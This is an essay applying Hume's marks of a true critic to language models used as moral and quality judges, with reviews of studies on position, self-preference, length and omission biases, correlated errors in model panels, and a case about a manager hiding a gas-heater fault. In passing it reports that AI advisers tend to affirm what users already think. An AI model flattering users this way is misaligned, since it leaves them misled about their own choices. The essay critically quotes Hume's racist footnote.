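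Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, tested something closer to the general point of view by asking whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when somebody else does it. Hume's judge is supposed to have learned to ignore this difference. Philosophers' judgements changed about as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction.

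### Could Hume have caught his own prejudice?

Hume added his footnote on race to "Of National Characters" in 1753, and it covered all the races he distinguished from whites. As evidence that they were inferior, he claimed that none of them had ever produced a civilised nation or an eminent individual. He had heard of a man in Jamaica with a reputation for learning, probably Francis Williams, who wrote Latin verse. Hume guessed that people admired him for slight accomplishments, as they might admire a parrot that could say a few words.

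Hume had described this mistake in his example of the witty Irishman. Yet when Hume heard of a black man who was an exception to his general rule, he explained him away. Hume knew how prejudice works but didn't recognise it in himself, just as the philosophers who knew about framing effects were still subject to them.

Part of the reason may be that a prejudice feels, to the person who has it, like experience or like reasonable doubt about a questionable report. Intelligence can make a prejudice harder to detect, because intelligent people are good at finding reasons. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* describes a reader called Mitchell who detests Kant's style. He accepts the first harsh criticism of Kant he finds and uses it to justify rejecting Kant's arguments. Like Hume, Mitchell could truthfully say that he has an argument.

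But Hume could have checked the footnote, since it was largely a claim about facts. He could have asked to see Williams's verses, and asked himself whether he would have compared a Scot who wrote them to a parrot. He could also have asked what chance of an education a slave had. He didn't doubt his view enough to do any of this.

In 1770 James Beattie, an Aberdeen philosopher who strongly opposed Hume's philosophy, objected that the people of Britain and France had been just as "savage" two thousand years earlier, and he cited the empires of Peru and Mexico. Beattie looked for the evidence that Hume had neglected because he wanted to find Hume wrong, not because he had a delicacy that Hume lacked. Before his death in 1776, Hume limited the footnote to black people and conceded that there had "scarcely ever", rather than never, been a civilised nation among them, but he kept the comparison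 to a parrot.

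## How far do language models show the marks of a true judge?

Hume said that whether a critic has the marks of a true judge is a question of fact (ST 25), so we can ask it about a machine too. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue any text it receives, and is then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many developers use these models as judges, asking a model which of two answers to a question is better and using its verdicts to rank or train other models. People also bring language models their own moral problems.

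Each of Hume's marks suggests a test.

| Mark | What the tester does | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Changes one detail of a case | Changes the verdict if the detail matters, and otherwise keeps it |
| Comparison | Swaps the order of two things | Still prefers the same one |
| Prejudice | Changes the author, the culture or the wording | Gives the same verdict |
| Good sense | Examines the judge's stated reasons | Gives reasons that support the verdict and that really led to it |
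| Practice | Gives the judge more training | Does better on the other four tests |

None of these tests needs a list of correct verdicts, though the tester does have to decide which details ought to matter.

### Matching people's answers

Most researchers have instead compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of paid online workers or of experts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and 52 of them did this. The three researchers doubt that such an answer can be the truth. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and different ways of combining their judgements give different results, as they did for Margaret's poetry committee. Snoswell and colleagues would rather know whether a model's verdicts stay within the bounds of reasonable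 disagreement, and whether it treats similar cases alike. Only 10 of the papers looked at reasonableness, and 28 looked at consistency.

A model that matches people's answers may be imitating them. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, distinguished moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their warning about a "facsimile problem", in which a model copies the look of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Critics who have only picked up reviewers' vocabulary present the same problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues also stressed that moral competence involves handling many considerations at once, some of them irrelevant. A tester can learn more by varying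 those considerations than by checking the verdict on a single version of a case.

### Delicacy

Hume wanted to test delicacy with small amounts of several ingredients mixed together, but most moral tests for language models give the model only the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 that made a model pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information. In the others, the researchers had already selected them, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model.

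In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), several models did significantly worse than people at finding the morally relevant features of a case when these were hidden among irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for newer models. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short moral cases, and eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each. They did this for a clean version of each case and for versions with a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation added.

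To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a string of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They scored the similarity of the lists, with 1 as the closest possible match. Each model's lists for the clean and noisy versions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for two unrelated cases averaged 0.61. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it left the lists' content much the same.

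Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could pass by giving the same bland list every time. Their baseline makes this unlikely, since such a model would also have given matching lists for unrelated cases. But unrelated cases differ greatly, and delicacy requires a response to small differences. For example, a carer might take fifty pounds from an old man's drawer to buy his medicine. Changing "his medicine" to "her cigarettes" leaves the story almost word for word the same, but a good judge should react quite differently. The study didn't include changes of this kind, so it tested only whether a judge ignores irrelevant details.

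A model may also notice the right features and still reach a different verdict when something irrelevant is added. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected emotional stories, for example about a foul smell, and put them before moral choices to measure how a model's choices shifted. Kilov and colleagues later borrowed these stories. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of choosing the action that follows a moral rule by more than 30 percent on average in cases with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, became over 20 percent more likely to call an everyday action wrong.

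GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly steady on two of the three sets of cases, so size may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. But the tasks also differed. Shaw and colleagues made the models choose between two actions almost immediately, while Kilov and colleagues let them reason at length and asked only for a list of features. Listing what matters is like tasting the iron in the wine, but a judge must also give each relevant feature the right weight and ignore the irrelevant ones.

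### Comparison

The simplest test of comparison is to show a judge the same two things in both orders. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, did this with twelve models and 2,205 pairs of answers to everyday requests, in seven languages including English and Yoruba. For each pair, a person had chosen the better answer, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. So the study concerns the quality of writing and information, and has little to do with morals.

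On average, models kept only 64.8 percent of their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. In 15 percent of comparisons they chose the first answer in both orders, and in 4.2 percent they chose the second. Among the best models, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4 percent of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86.8 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1 percent. A tester has to count the changed verdicts, because checking for an overall lean towards one position can miss them. Qwen3-32B had almost no such lean, yet it changed about a third of its verdicts.

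A developer can deal with some of this by always asking about each pair in both orders and treating conflicting answers as a tie. The order of the pairs can also ruin the test. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a set of 250 pairs of posters, logos, book covers, technical designs and similar work. Three human experts, told to ignore popularity, chose the better crafted item in each pair. When Wu, Zeng and colleagues checked their test, they found three faults.

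The better item came first in 95.6 percent of the pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have achieved that score. A model biased toward the first answer would therefore have appeared to have excellent taste. The image file names also often indicated the better item, because many of the good items had a revealing word in their names, and a rule that used only the names scored 91.2 percent. Both faults are easy to correct by shuffling the positions and renaming the files.

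The third fault was that the pairs were too easy. The experts agreed unanimously on 247 of the 250. After Wu and colleagues shuffled the positions, all five models they tested got every pair right for brands, books and technical work. Only the visual pairs separated the models, with scores from about 84 to 91 percent. A perfect score on easy pairs is like ranking Milton above Ogilby, which Hume thought anyone could do. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a category with perfect scores as unmeasured. They also recommend publishing the scores of the mindless rules next to the models' scores, so that readers can see how much judgement a good score required.

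Harder pairs would bring back the old problem of expert disagreement, which is greater in close cases. Wu and colleagues drop any pair on which fewer than 60 percent of the experts agree. This makes the scores more reliable, but it removes the cases where blameless variation is most likely, so the test provides little evidence of how a model handles them.

### Prejudice

Hume's prejudiced critic favours his friends, and a language model acting as a judge can similarly favour models from the same company. Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often a judge chose answers from its own family of models with how often people and other judges chose the same answers. In nine of the twelve combinations they tried, the judge favoured its own family, by between 5 and 11 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, which depend most on taste, and smallest for safety.

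The effect doesn't neatly follow model families. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The most likely explanation is that a judge responds to a familiar style. Hume thought it innocent for a private reader to prefer authors who resemble him, but this is harder to excuse in a judge whose verdicts decide which model ranks first. Hiding the author's name can't remove this bias, because the style is in the text.

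Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. On overall quality, when the two answers were similar in length, the judges chose the longer one as often as people did. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer answers may contain more, so part of this gap could be a real disagreement about what makes an answer good.

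We know much less about cultural prejudice. In the PRIMEAPE study, three judges agreed with people about safety in Yoruba only 6 percent of the time, because they almost always declared one answer safer when people usually saw no difference. But the seven languages had different numbers of comparisons, and English had extra kinds of task, so the study doesn't attribute the gaps between languages to language alone. On moral judgment, the main evidence concerns the tests. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theories behind them came from Western philosophy and psychology, and Kilov and colleagues used only English cases built on a Western list of moral concerns.

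Hume's remark that we approve of the same qualities in China as in England suggests a better test. A tester could move a story about a dishonest shopkeeper from Leeds to Chengdu, keep the conduct the same, and see whether the model's verdict changes. The tester would have to choose the stories carefully, because some customs change what an act means, as when refusing a gift is modest in one place and insulting in another.

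### One wording or another

The same choice can also look different when it is worded differently. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested this in moral cases by changing what would happen if nobody acted. In one case, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and the driver's friend knows how to put it down humanely. In one version, the friend will do so only if the driver tells him to, and the model has to say whether the driver should tell him. In the other, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop him.

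Someone who thinks the deer should be put down will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. Answering no to both means letting the deer live in one version and die in the other, simply because that is what would happen anyway. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias.

They tried 218 such pairs on eight models. On average the models answered consistently in 64 percent of the pairs, no to both questions in 30 percent, and yes to both in 6 percent. Gemma 3 12B answered no to both in 55 percent of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6 percent but answered yes to both in 23 percent, so it was biased towards intervening and wasn't especially consistent. Among five further models, GPT-4o answered no to both in 6 percent of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18 percent and GLM-4.6 in 25 percent.

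These figures overstate how often the bias appears in general. To find difficult cases, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the cases where the answers supported opposite outcomes. In a random sample from all their cases, the figure for the same eight models was about 17 percent.

There is also a philosophical objection to calling it a bias. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A driver might think that it isn't his place to order a death or to forbid one, and answer no both times on principle. The test treats the difference between acting and not acting as irrelevant, which is a moral view that a Kantian might reject. The paper doesn't claim that acting is better than not acting. But a person who held the driver's principle could state it and would apply it in every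 case of the same kind. A model that answers no to both questions in a third of the cases, and gives consistent answers about outcomes in the rest, probably has no such principle, though a subtle one could produce the same pattern.

### Good sense

We can check a judge's reasons by hiding the verdict and asking a reader which verdict the reasons support. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with 390 model-written explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu. When a model's verdict differed from the human one, readers could identify the model's answer from 87 percent of its explanations, while only 2 percent pointed to the answer people had preferred.

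The models' reasons usually fit their verdicts, whether or not people agreed with the verdicts. A developer who reads a clear, well-argued explanation therefore learns very little about whether the model has judged well. Where a model disagreed with people, it may sometimes have been right, since the human verdict on each pair of answers was one person's choice, reviewed by another. Asking for explanations didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. It raised the models' agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when they judged all five qualities at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they judged each quality separately.

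Hume's critic needs good sense to reach the verdict, so it isn't enough to find supporting reasons afterwards. Mitchell, the reader who detested Kant's style, also had reasons that fitted his verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers asked models to justify their moral verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications.

A tester could check whether a model's stated reason affects its judgment by changing the fact on which the reason relies. Suppose a model condemns a landlord because he knew that the roof was unsafe. The tester rewrites the story so that the landlord had no way of knowing. If the model condemns him just as severely and gives a new reason, the first reason didn't affect its judgment.

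Lee and colleagues have indirect evidence that the order of reasoning matters. They tried four ways of making the models reason before giving a final answer about cases like the deer. The table gives the average for the eight models.

| What the model did before its final answer | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reasoned step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
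| Stated a general moral principle, then applied it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Gave a first answer, then argued against it | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Gave a first answer, then imagined the reverse situation | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Hume's advice to look at a thing in different lights seems to favour the last two methods, but they made the models less consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when it is uncertain, and that once it has written a first answer, the reasoning that follows justifies it. If so, the models resemble Mitchell. They do better when they consider the principle before they answer.

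Even the better methods replaced some refusals to act with a tendency to act in both versions, so consistency improved less than the drop in omission bias suggests. They also didn't help every model. When Llama 3.1 8B had to state a principle first, it answered no to both questions 90 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to reflect, but reflecting didn't help them. The instructions combined several kinds of reflection, so we can't tell whether settling on a principle first would help people too.

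### Practice

Comparing smaller and larger models from the same family gives a rough idea of what more practice does, because larger models usually learn from at least as much text and can retain more of it. In all three families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered no to both questions less often. The rate fell from 49 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 11 percent in the 70B version, from 55 to 30 percent in Gemma 3, and from 27 to 17 percent in Qwen 3.5. In PRIMEAPE, the smallest models were also among the worst at keeping the same verdict when the order changed. But size isn't the same as practice, and Lee and colleagues warn that the models may differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them to follow instructions.

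The kind of training matters as well as the amount. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, note growing evidence that more capable models come closer to human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate work by developers, who train the models on people's preferences and search for harmful behaviour. A capable model without such training, or one whose safety training has been removed, doesn't match those intuitions as closely. Yet in nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people who learned that an AI system was more intelligent tended to assume that it was more moral too.

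For writing and other creative work, there is more direct evidence that a model can learn from examples what nobody has managed to put into rules. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, humour, mathematics and journalism, along with records of which texts people had chosen, such as stories that won prizes and papers that journals or conferences accepted. They compared two ways of predicting these choices. One used scores on written criteria, such as "uses verbal economy", and simple checks that a program could run. The other also trained a model on the texts and people's choices.

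The model that learned from the texts predicted better in every field. The written criteria captured at least 85 percent of what could be predicted in law, journalism, coding and mathematics, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues also found that putting more emphasis on the written criteria made the model lose more of what the criteria left out.

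This supports Hume's decision to make experienced judges, rather than the rules of art, his standard. A critic who has read a thousand stories knows something that a list of criteria omits. But the trained model learned to predict what editors, prize juries and voters had chosen. If a jury favoured its friends, or readers voted for whatever was already popular, the model will have learned that too, except where the researchers identified and removed such influences. They checked for some, such as the time of day when a text was posted.

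None of these studies ran a comparable experiment that gave a model increasing experience of moral cases and tested it along the way. For morals, we know that larger models are steadier in some respects and that developers can move a model towards common opinion, but we don't know whether practice gives a model finer moral discrimination, as Hume thought it did for critics.

### Do several models make a panel?

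Hume wanted a joint verdict, and developers often get one by taking a majority vote among several models. By the jury theorem, this helps if the judges' errors are independent. But Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges in their study agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong about the same pair 69 percent of the time. In 8.9 percent of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which the human judge had rejected.

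A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges on a panel is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). For example, *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 model configurations that checked labels for products in online shops. The correlation was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent judges.

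Two other studies give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 of roughly a thousand items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judging which of two answers people preferred were worth 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict from the ten provides only that much evidence.

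Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.36 no panel can be equivalent to more than 2.8 independent judges. A panel has to include judges who make different mistakes, and it isn't clear how to find them. In the shopping study, models from different families had a lower correlation (0.34) than models from the same family (0.53). But Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from different families agreed with one another about as much as judges from the same family, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the family, the style of instruction or the random starting point of training didn't remove the shared errors.

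A panel equivalent to two or three judges can still be better than one. The shopping panel outperformed each of its members. But in PRIMEAPE, the majority vote of the best five judges scored 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone, and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. One probable reason for the difference is that PRIMEAPE had one judge clearly ahead of the rest, so the others could outvote it when it was right.

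In all four of these studies, the researchers could check answers, labels or other judgments against a reference and count the errors. None had a panel judge moral cases, where there may be no such reference. The omission test gives a hint of how such a panel might vote, though. Of the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested, ten answered no to both versions more often than yes to both. We can't tell from the totals whether the models did this in the same cases. If they did, a vote among them would preserve the bias towards inaction, and the large majority would make it look like considered agreement.

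## Can Hume's criteria specify a trustworthy artificial moral judge?

A developer could try to build Hume's judge instead of taking a vote among biased models. Philosophers proposed something similar before people began asking chatbots for moral advice.

### An adviser modelled on the ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, described software that would collect the facts a person has no time to collect and say which option best fits that person's own principles. It might tell someone who cares about the environment which bin to put a cup in, or find a restaurant that avoids intensively farmed meat. They modelled it on Firth's ideal observer, but Firth's observer reacts the same way whoever is asking, while the adviser's answers take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".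 To prevent wicked uses, moral experts would build in filters, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal.

In Hume's terms, this adviser corrects ignorance and inconsistency but corrects partiality only if the user wants it to. The general point of view demands more, since a speaker who calls someone vicious has to set aside his own interest. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai similarly object that the adviser works only for people who already have the right values.

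Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice could lead users to change their principles. A man who tells the adviser to be strictly utilitarian may learn that he should give away most of his income, and then decide to give a third of it or to stop being a utilitarian. This could well happen, but only if the user dislikes the advice, and a selfish user will probably be happy with selfish advice.

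Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a method closer to Hume's. They want to build human moral judgement into AI while dealing with faults such as ignorance, confusion and bias, and their test case is the allocation of kidneys for transplant.

### Are language models already true critics?

Language models learn from what people have written, so nobody has to give them a list of principles. Arguably, they come closer than any person to Hume's true judge. They have processed more poems and criticism than anybody could read, which seems to give them practice and comparison. They have no friends among the authors and no personal circumstances to forget, and they can detect small differences of rhythm and wording. They may feel nothing, but they learn from the record of what generations of readers felt, so their verdicts could reproduce the agreement those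 readers slowly reached.

Some of this conflicts with the test results, since models often favour a familiar style or the answer they see first. The claim about the record of past feeling also has a weakness. If the readers in van de Rijt's example had given their own taste no weight, 95 percent of them would have kept choosing the king's favourite poem for ever. A model that only repeated which poems people praise would preserve past favourites in the same way. Real models also respond to the words of the poem, but they learned which words to favour from the same praise.

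Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes a comparable suggestion about morals, that a language model might reach impartiality by combining many people's standpoints into a "view from everywhere". Philosophers such as John Rawls tried to reach it by asking people to imagine that they didn't know their own class, race or sex. Neuman offers his suggestion as a hypothesis to test, and warns that a model with no human identity isn't necessarily free of culture. The written record represents some standpoints far more than others, and contains few books by Roman slaves, for example.

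### A manager who hides a safety fault

Suppose Helen manages thirty people who make portable gas heaters. Tests show that a valve on the new model sometimes leaks. She expects the company to close the workshop if it finds out, so she leaves the failed tests out of her report. The company later discovers this and asks an AI system to judge what she did.

Hume wanted the judge to know all the circumstances, which here include what Helen knew. If she thought a faulty gauge had caused the failures, she made a mistake, as Oedipus did, but if she knew the valves leaked, she hid a danger.

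Hume didn't explain how to get the facts from people who have reasons to distort them. The designer has to decide whose account the system receives, and what it does when an important fact is missing, such as how often the valve leaks. Kilov and colleagues count recognising such gaps as one of five parts of moral competence. The system could give a conditional verdict, or none until someone fills the gap. The designer should also check that the verdict stays the same whether the question comes from Helen, a customer or the company's lawyer. Richter (2026) warns in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that AI advisers tend to affirm what the user already thinks.

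**Circle.** Helen's staff know her best and would probably praise her. The people who buy the heaters in shops have never met her, so they barely figure in the narrow circle of the *Treatise*. The moral *Enquiry* includes them by appealing to humanity, but Hume never clearly said that strangers' interests count in full.

A designer has to settle this, because the verdict depends on it. She might specify that everyone the leak could injure counts as much as the staff. That is a sensible rule, but it is a moral decision that Hume didn't make. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would leave this decision to the user, so if Helen had consulted it and put loyalty to her staff first, it might have helped her hide the fault. A filter against advice to kill might not have blocked that advice, since each buyer faces only a small risk.

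**Tendency.** Suppose that hiding a fault like this saves thirty jobs worth 5 units each, a benefit of 150, but in one case in twenty also leads to a fire that does 6,000 units of harm. The usual effect is +150, but the average is 150 − 6,000/20 = −150. As with Edmund, spectators would tend to respond to the usual effect, so the designer has to specify the average effect and find a reliable estimate of how often fires happen. She shouldn't rely on a language model's general impression for this estimate, because newspapers report the hidden faults that killed someone, while the harmless ones seldom come to light.

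Hume was also judging character, and Helen's act is only a sign of hers. It could show loyalty, indifference to strangers or fear of her employer. The company probably also wants to know things such as whether the act was wrong and whether to dismiss her. Hume's account of justice helps answer whether it was wrong. People buy heaters without testing them because they trust manufacturers to report faults, and this trust depends on nearly everyone following the rule that faults must be reported. Helen therefore did something wrong even if this valve would never have hurt anybody. That doesn't settle whether to dismiss her, and the designer should make the system answer each question separately.

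Hume asks for a joint verdict but gives no method for combining the judges' opinions. Suppose three judges agree that Helen is to blame only if she knew the leak was dangerous and had a safe way to report it.

| | Did she know? | Could she report it safely? | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

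Helen is not to blame if the judges vote on the verdict, but she is if they vote on each question and then apply their agreed rule. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Voting on each question lets the company give Helen reasons that support the verdict, but the result may depend on how somebody divided the case into questions. The designer has to choose a method before knowing which one favours Helen.

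She also has to choose the judges. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser that uses several language models, but models often make the same mistakes. A better panel would include someone who has lost a job in a closure and someone injured by a faulty product.

Suppose the judges all agree that Helen should have reported the fault, but six would dismiss her and four would give her a warning. Hume would have us look for a defect on each side and, if we find none, accept that the difference is blameless. The company still has to act, and the system's designer has to decide what to show it. Neuman points out that a single moderate answer can hide the fact that people fall into groups with incompatible values. A single confident answer can hide it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering dilemmas about self-driving cars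 showed almost all-or-nothing preferences where people's were more evenly spread. A system like that might recommend dismissal nearly every time. It would be better for the system to report the six-to-four split, with the reasons on each side, and leave the decision to a person who is accountable for it.

### Does a judge without feelings only predict?

A system could do all this well and still feel nothing about Helen. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that, on a Humean view, believing an act wrong amounts to disapproving of it, and that their adviser can't replace this feeling. But they think it could fill the other roles of emotions in making judgements, and do so better. Emotions give us quick answers when we have no time to calculate, and they draw our attention to things that may matter morally. They also mislead us, as when people condemn homosexuality out of disgust. Software without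 disgust would not be misled in this way directly, but it would still learn to condemn Thomas and Luke if it learned from their neighbours' verdicts.

If a moral judgement is a belief about what one would feel from the general point of view, a system that predicts such feelings comes close to judging. The master who compares Brutus with his servant also predicts a feeling, but he has felt approval before and knows what he is predicting.

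Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, gives a different reason for denying that such systems judge. He thinks someone who makes a moral judgement can step back from any inclination and ask whether it would be good to act on it. A system that has learned to predict people's verdicts can't step back from its own goal in this way, and Sparks fears that it would entrench the opinions of imperfect people from one time and place. He doesn't rule out a machine that can judge, but he says nobody yet knows how to build one.

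For a company deciding whether to rely on the system, what the system predicts matters more than its lack of feeling. A colour-blind decorator with a good instrument can match paint well, and his customers can check the result by looking at the wall. The company could similarly check the system by asking a group of people for their verdict on Helen, letting them hear from her staff and from a family whose heater leaked, and then asking them again. If the system's verdict is closer to their first answers, it is predicting public opinion, but if it is closer to their second answers, there is some evidence that it can predict corrected sentiment.

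This check isn't available where nobody has corrected their feelings yet. Roman citizens could have shown a predictor what they thought about slavery, but not what they would have thought after listening properly to slaves. Predicting that accurately would have been very valuable, but the predictor would have had almost nothing to learn it from. A person can have a new feeling in such a case, as the early opponents of slavery did, and other people can then find out whether they share it.

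The missing feeling matters more if the system acts on its own verdicts. When it only advises, the company's managers can recall the heaters out of their own concern for customers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it. A system that ran the factory would need a substitute for that concern, and accurate predictions of disapproval wouldn't be enough.

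### Are paid raters true judges?

Developers already train models on human approval. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second program is trained to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, describes this as combining the opinions of many "true judges", and so "effectively industrializing Hume's standard", though he is writing about the style of AI text, not about morals.

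The comparison works only if the raters are true judges, and Karim simply assumes they are experts. Hume thought true judges were rare, so it would be surprising if a company could hire thousands of them.

Karim's experiment gives a reason for doubt. He asked 117 American adults, recruited through a website for paid studies, to rate answers from four language models on clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. A single factor accounted for 63 percent of the variation in their ratings, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Karim thinks the raters' general impression of each answer influenced all their ratings of it. Hume's judge, by contrast, can distinguish the separate qualities of a work, as a good taster can detect iron or leather in wine. The result isn't conclusive, because good answers may really be good in several ways, and the raters that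 developers hire may be more discerning than Karim's.

Another problem with using ratings to train a moral judge is that approbation is a response to a person's character, while a rater who compares two answers about Helen is judging the answers. One answer might say bluntly that she put strangers in danger to protect her friends. The other might praise her devotion to her team, call the situation difficult and suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. The rater may prefer the second because it is kinder and better written, and the model will learn to write that way. Neuman observes that a model can seem calm and wise simply because training has selected a restrained, inclusive vocabulary. He concludes that a system trained to win raters' approval conforms with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

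Delphi, a system trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements, faced a related difficulty. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, critics objected that these people came from a narrow range of backgrounds. They objected more strongly because Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, although it only represented what those people thought.

A developer could bring raters closer to Hume's standard. She could select them by testing whether they notice a small but important change in a case, and ask what they think of Helen before showing them any answers. She could also let them hear from the people affected and then record their verdicts again. This would be slow and expensive and produce far fewer ratings, but they would at least measure the right thing.

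### Who certifies the judge?

A company could truthfully say that it designed its system to be impartial, perceptive and well informed, but somebody would have to test whether the system has those qualities. A system built with every step of Helen's case in mind could still fail the test. Tests of consistency would not be enough, because a system could pass all of them while following a rule that gives strangers no weight.

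Popularity is poor evidence of good moral judgment. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* article about moral competence, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But he thinks that people who speak of "moral expertise" are assuming an ability that nobody yet has tests for. He wants tests with questions that weren't in the models' training data, asked in several formats and with one detail changed at a time. A model's judgment of a man who lied to his wife should change if he was keeping her birthday party a surprise, but not if he lied on a Monday.

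Even a good set of tests supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a tester tries 300 new cases and finds no serious errors. If the system made serious errors in 1 percent of cases, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, but a system that answers a million questions a year could still make thousands of serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the questions people will ask. Success with safety faults is weak evidence of how the system will handle a family quarrel, and a new version of the model needs new tests.

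The choice of tester matters too. *Governing AI through character*, which examines the public documents of the AI company Anthropic, points out that a developer's own judgements influence the system early, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. If the developer also writes the tests, it will probably build the same assumptions into them. Giubilini and Savulescu would consult a pool of moral experts, but somebody has to choose the experts, and philosophers with a degree in ethics were still swayed by the order of the cases.

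Hume treated a judge's qualifications as questions of fact, to be argued from evidence. That works best when the people arguing want different results. James Beattie found the weakness in Hume's footnote on race because he was looking for one. For a system that judges cases like Helen's, a trade union and a consumers' group could each write half of the tests. The union would look for verdicts that ignore what a closure does to a town, and the consumers' group would look for verdicts that excuse dangerous loyalty. Their tests would still miss any prejudice the two groups share.

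### Does relying on it weaken people's own judgement?

If practice and conversation improve people's judgement, as Hume thought, people who get their verdicts from a machine may become worse judges. The Cosmos Institute's essay *The Artificial Spectator* warns of people "who can receive moral judgments but can no longer generate them". Its argument draws on Hume's friend Adam Smith, who thought that we learn to judge ourselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see us. Someone who asks a chatbot instead skips that step.

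This fear is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Landes and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely heavily on satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction. Moral judgement may not decline in the same way, because people still have to deal with their families and colleagues whether or not they ask a machine for advice.

Relying on one system could do a different kind of damage even if nobody's judgement got worse. If all ten people on Helen's panel had consulted the same chatbot, their agreement would be little better evidence than the chatbot's opinion alone. If developers then trained the next model on those ten verdicts, that model would be learning from its predecessor while appearing to learn from people. Richter adds that people may hand over responsibility along with judgement. A manager who dismisses Helen "because the system said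 so" leaves her with nobody to argue with.

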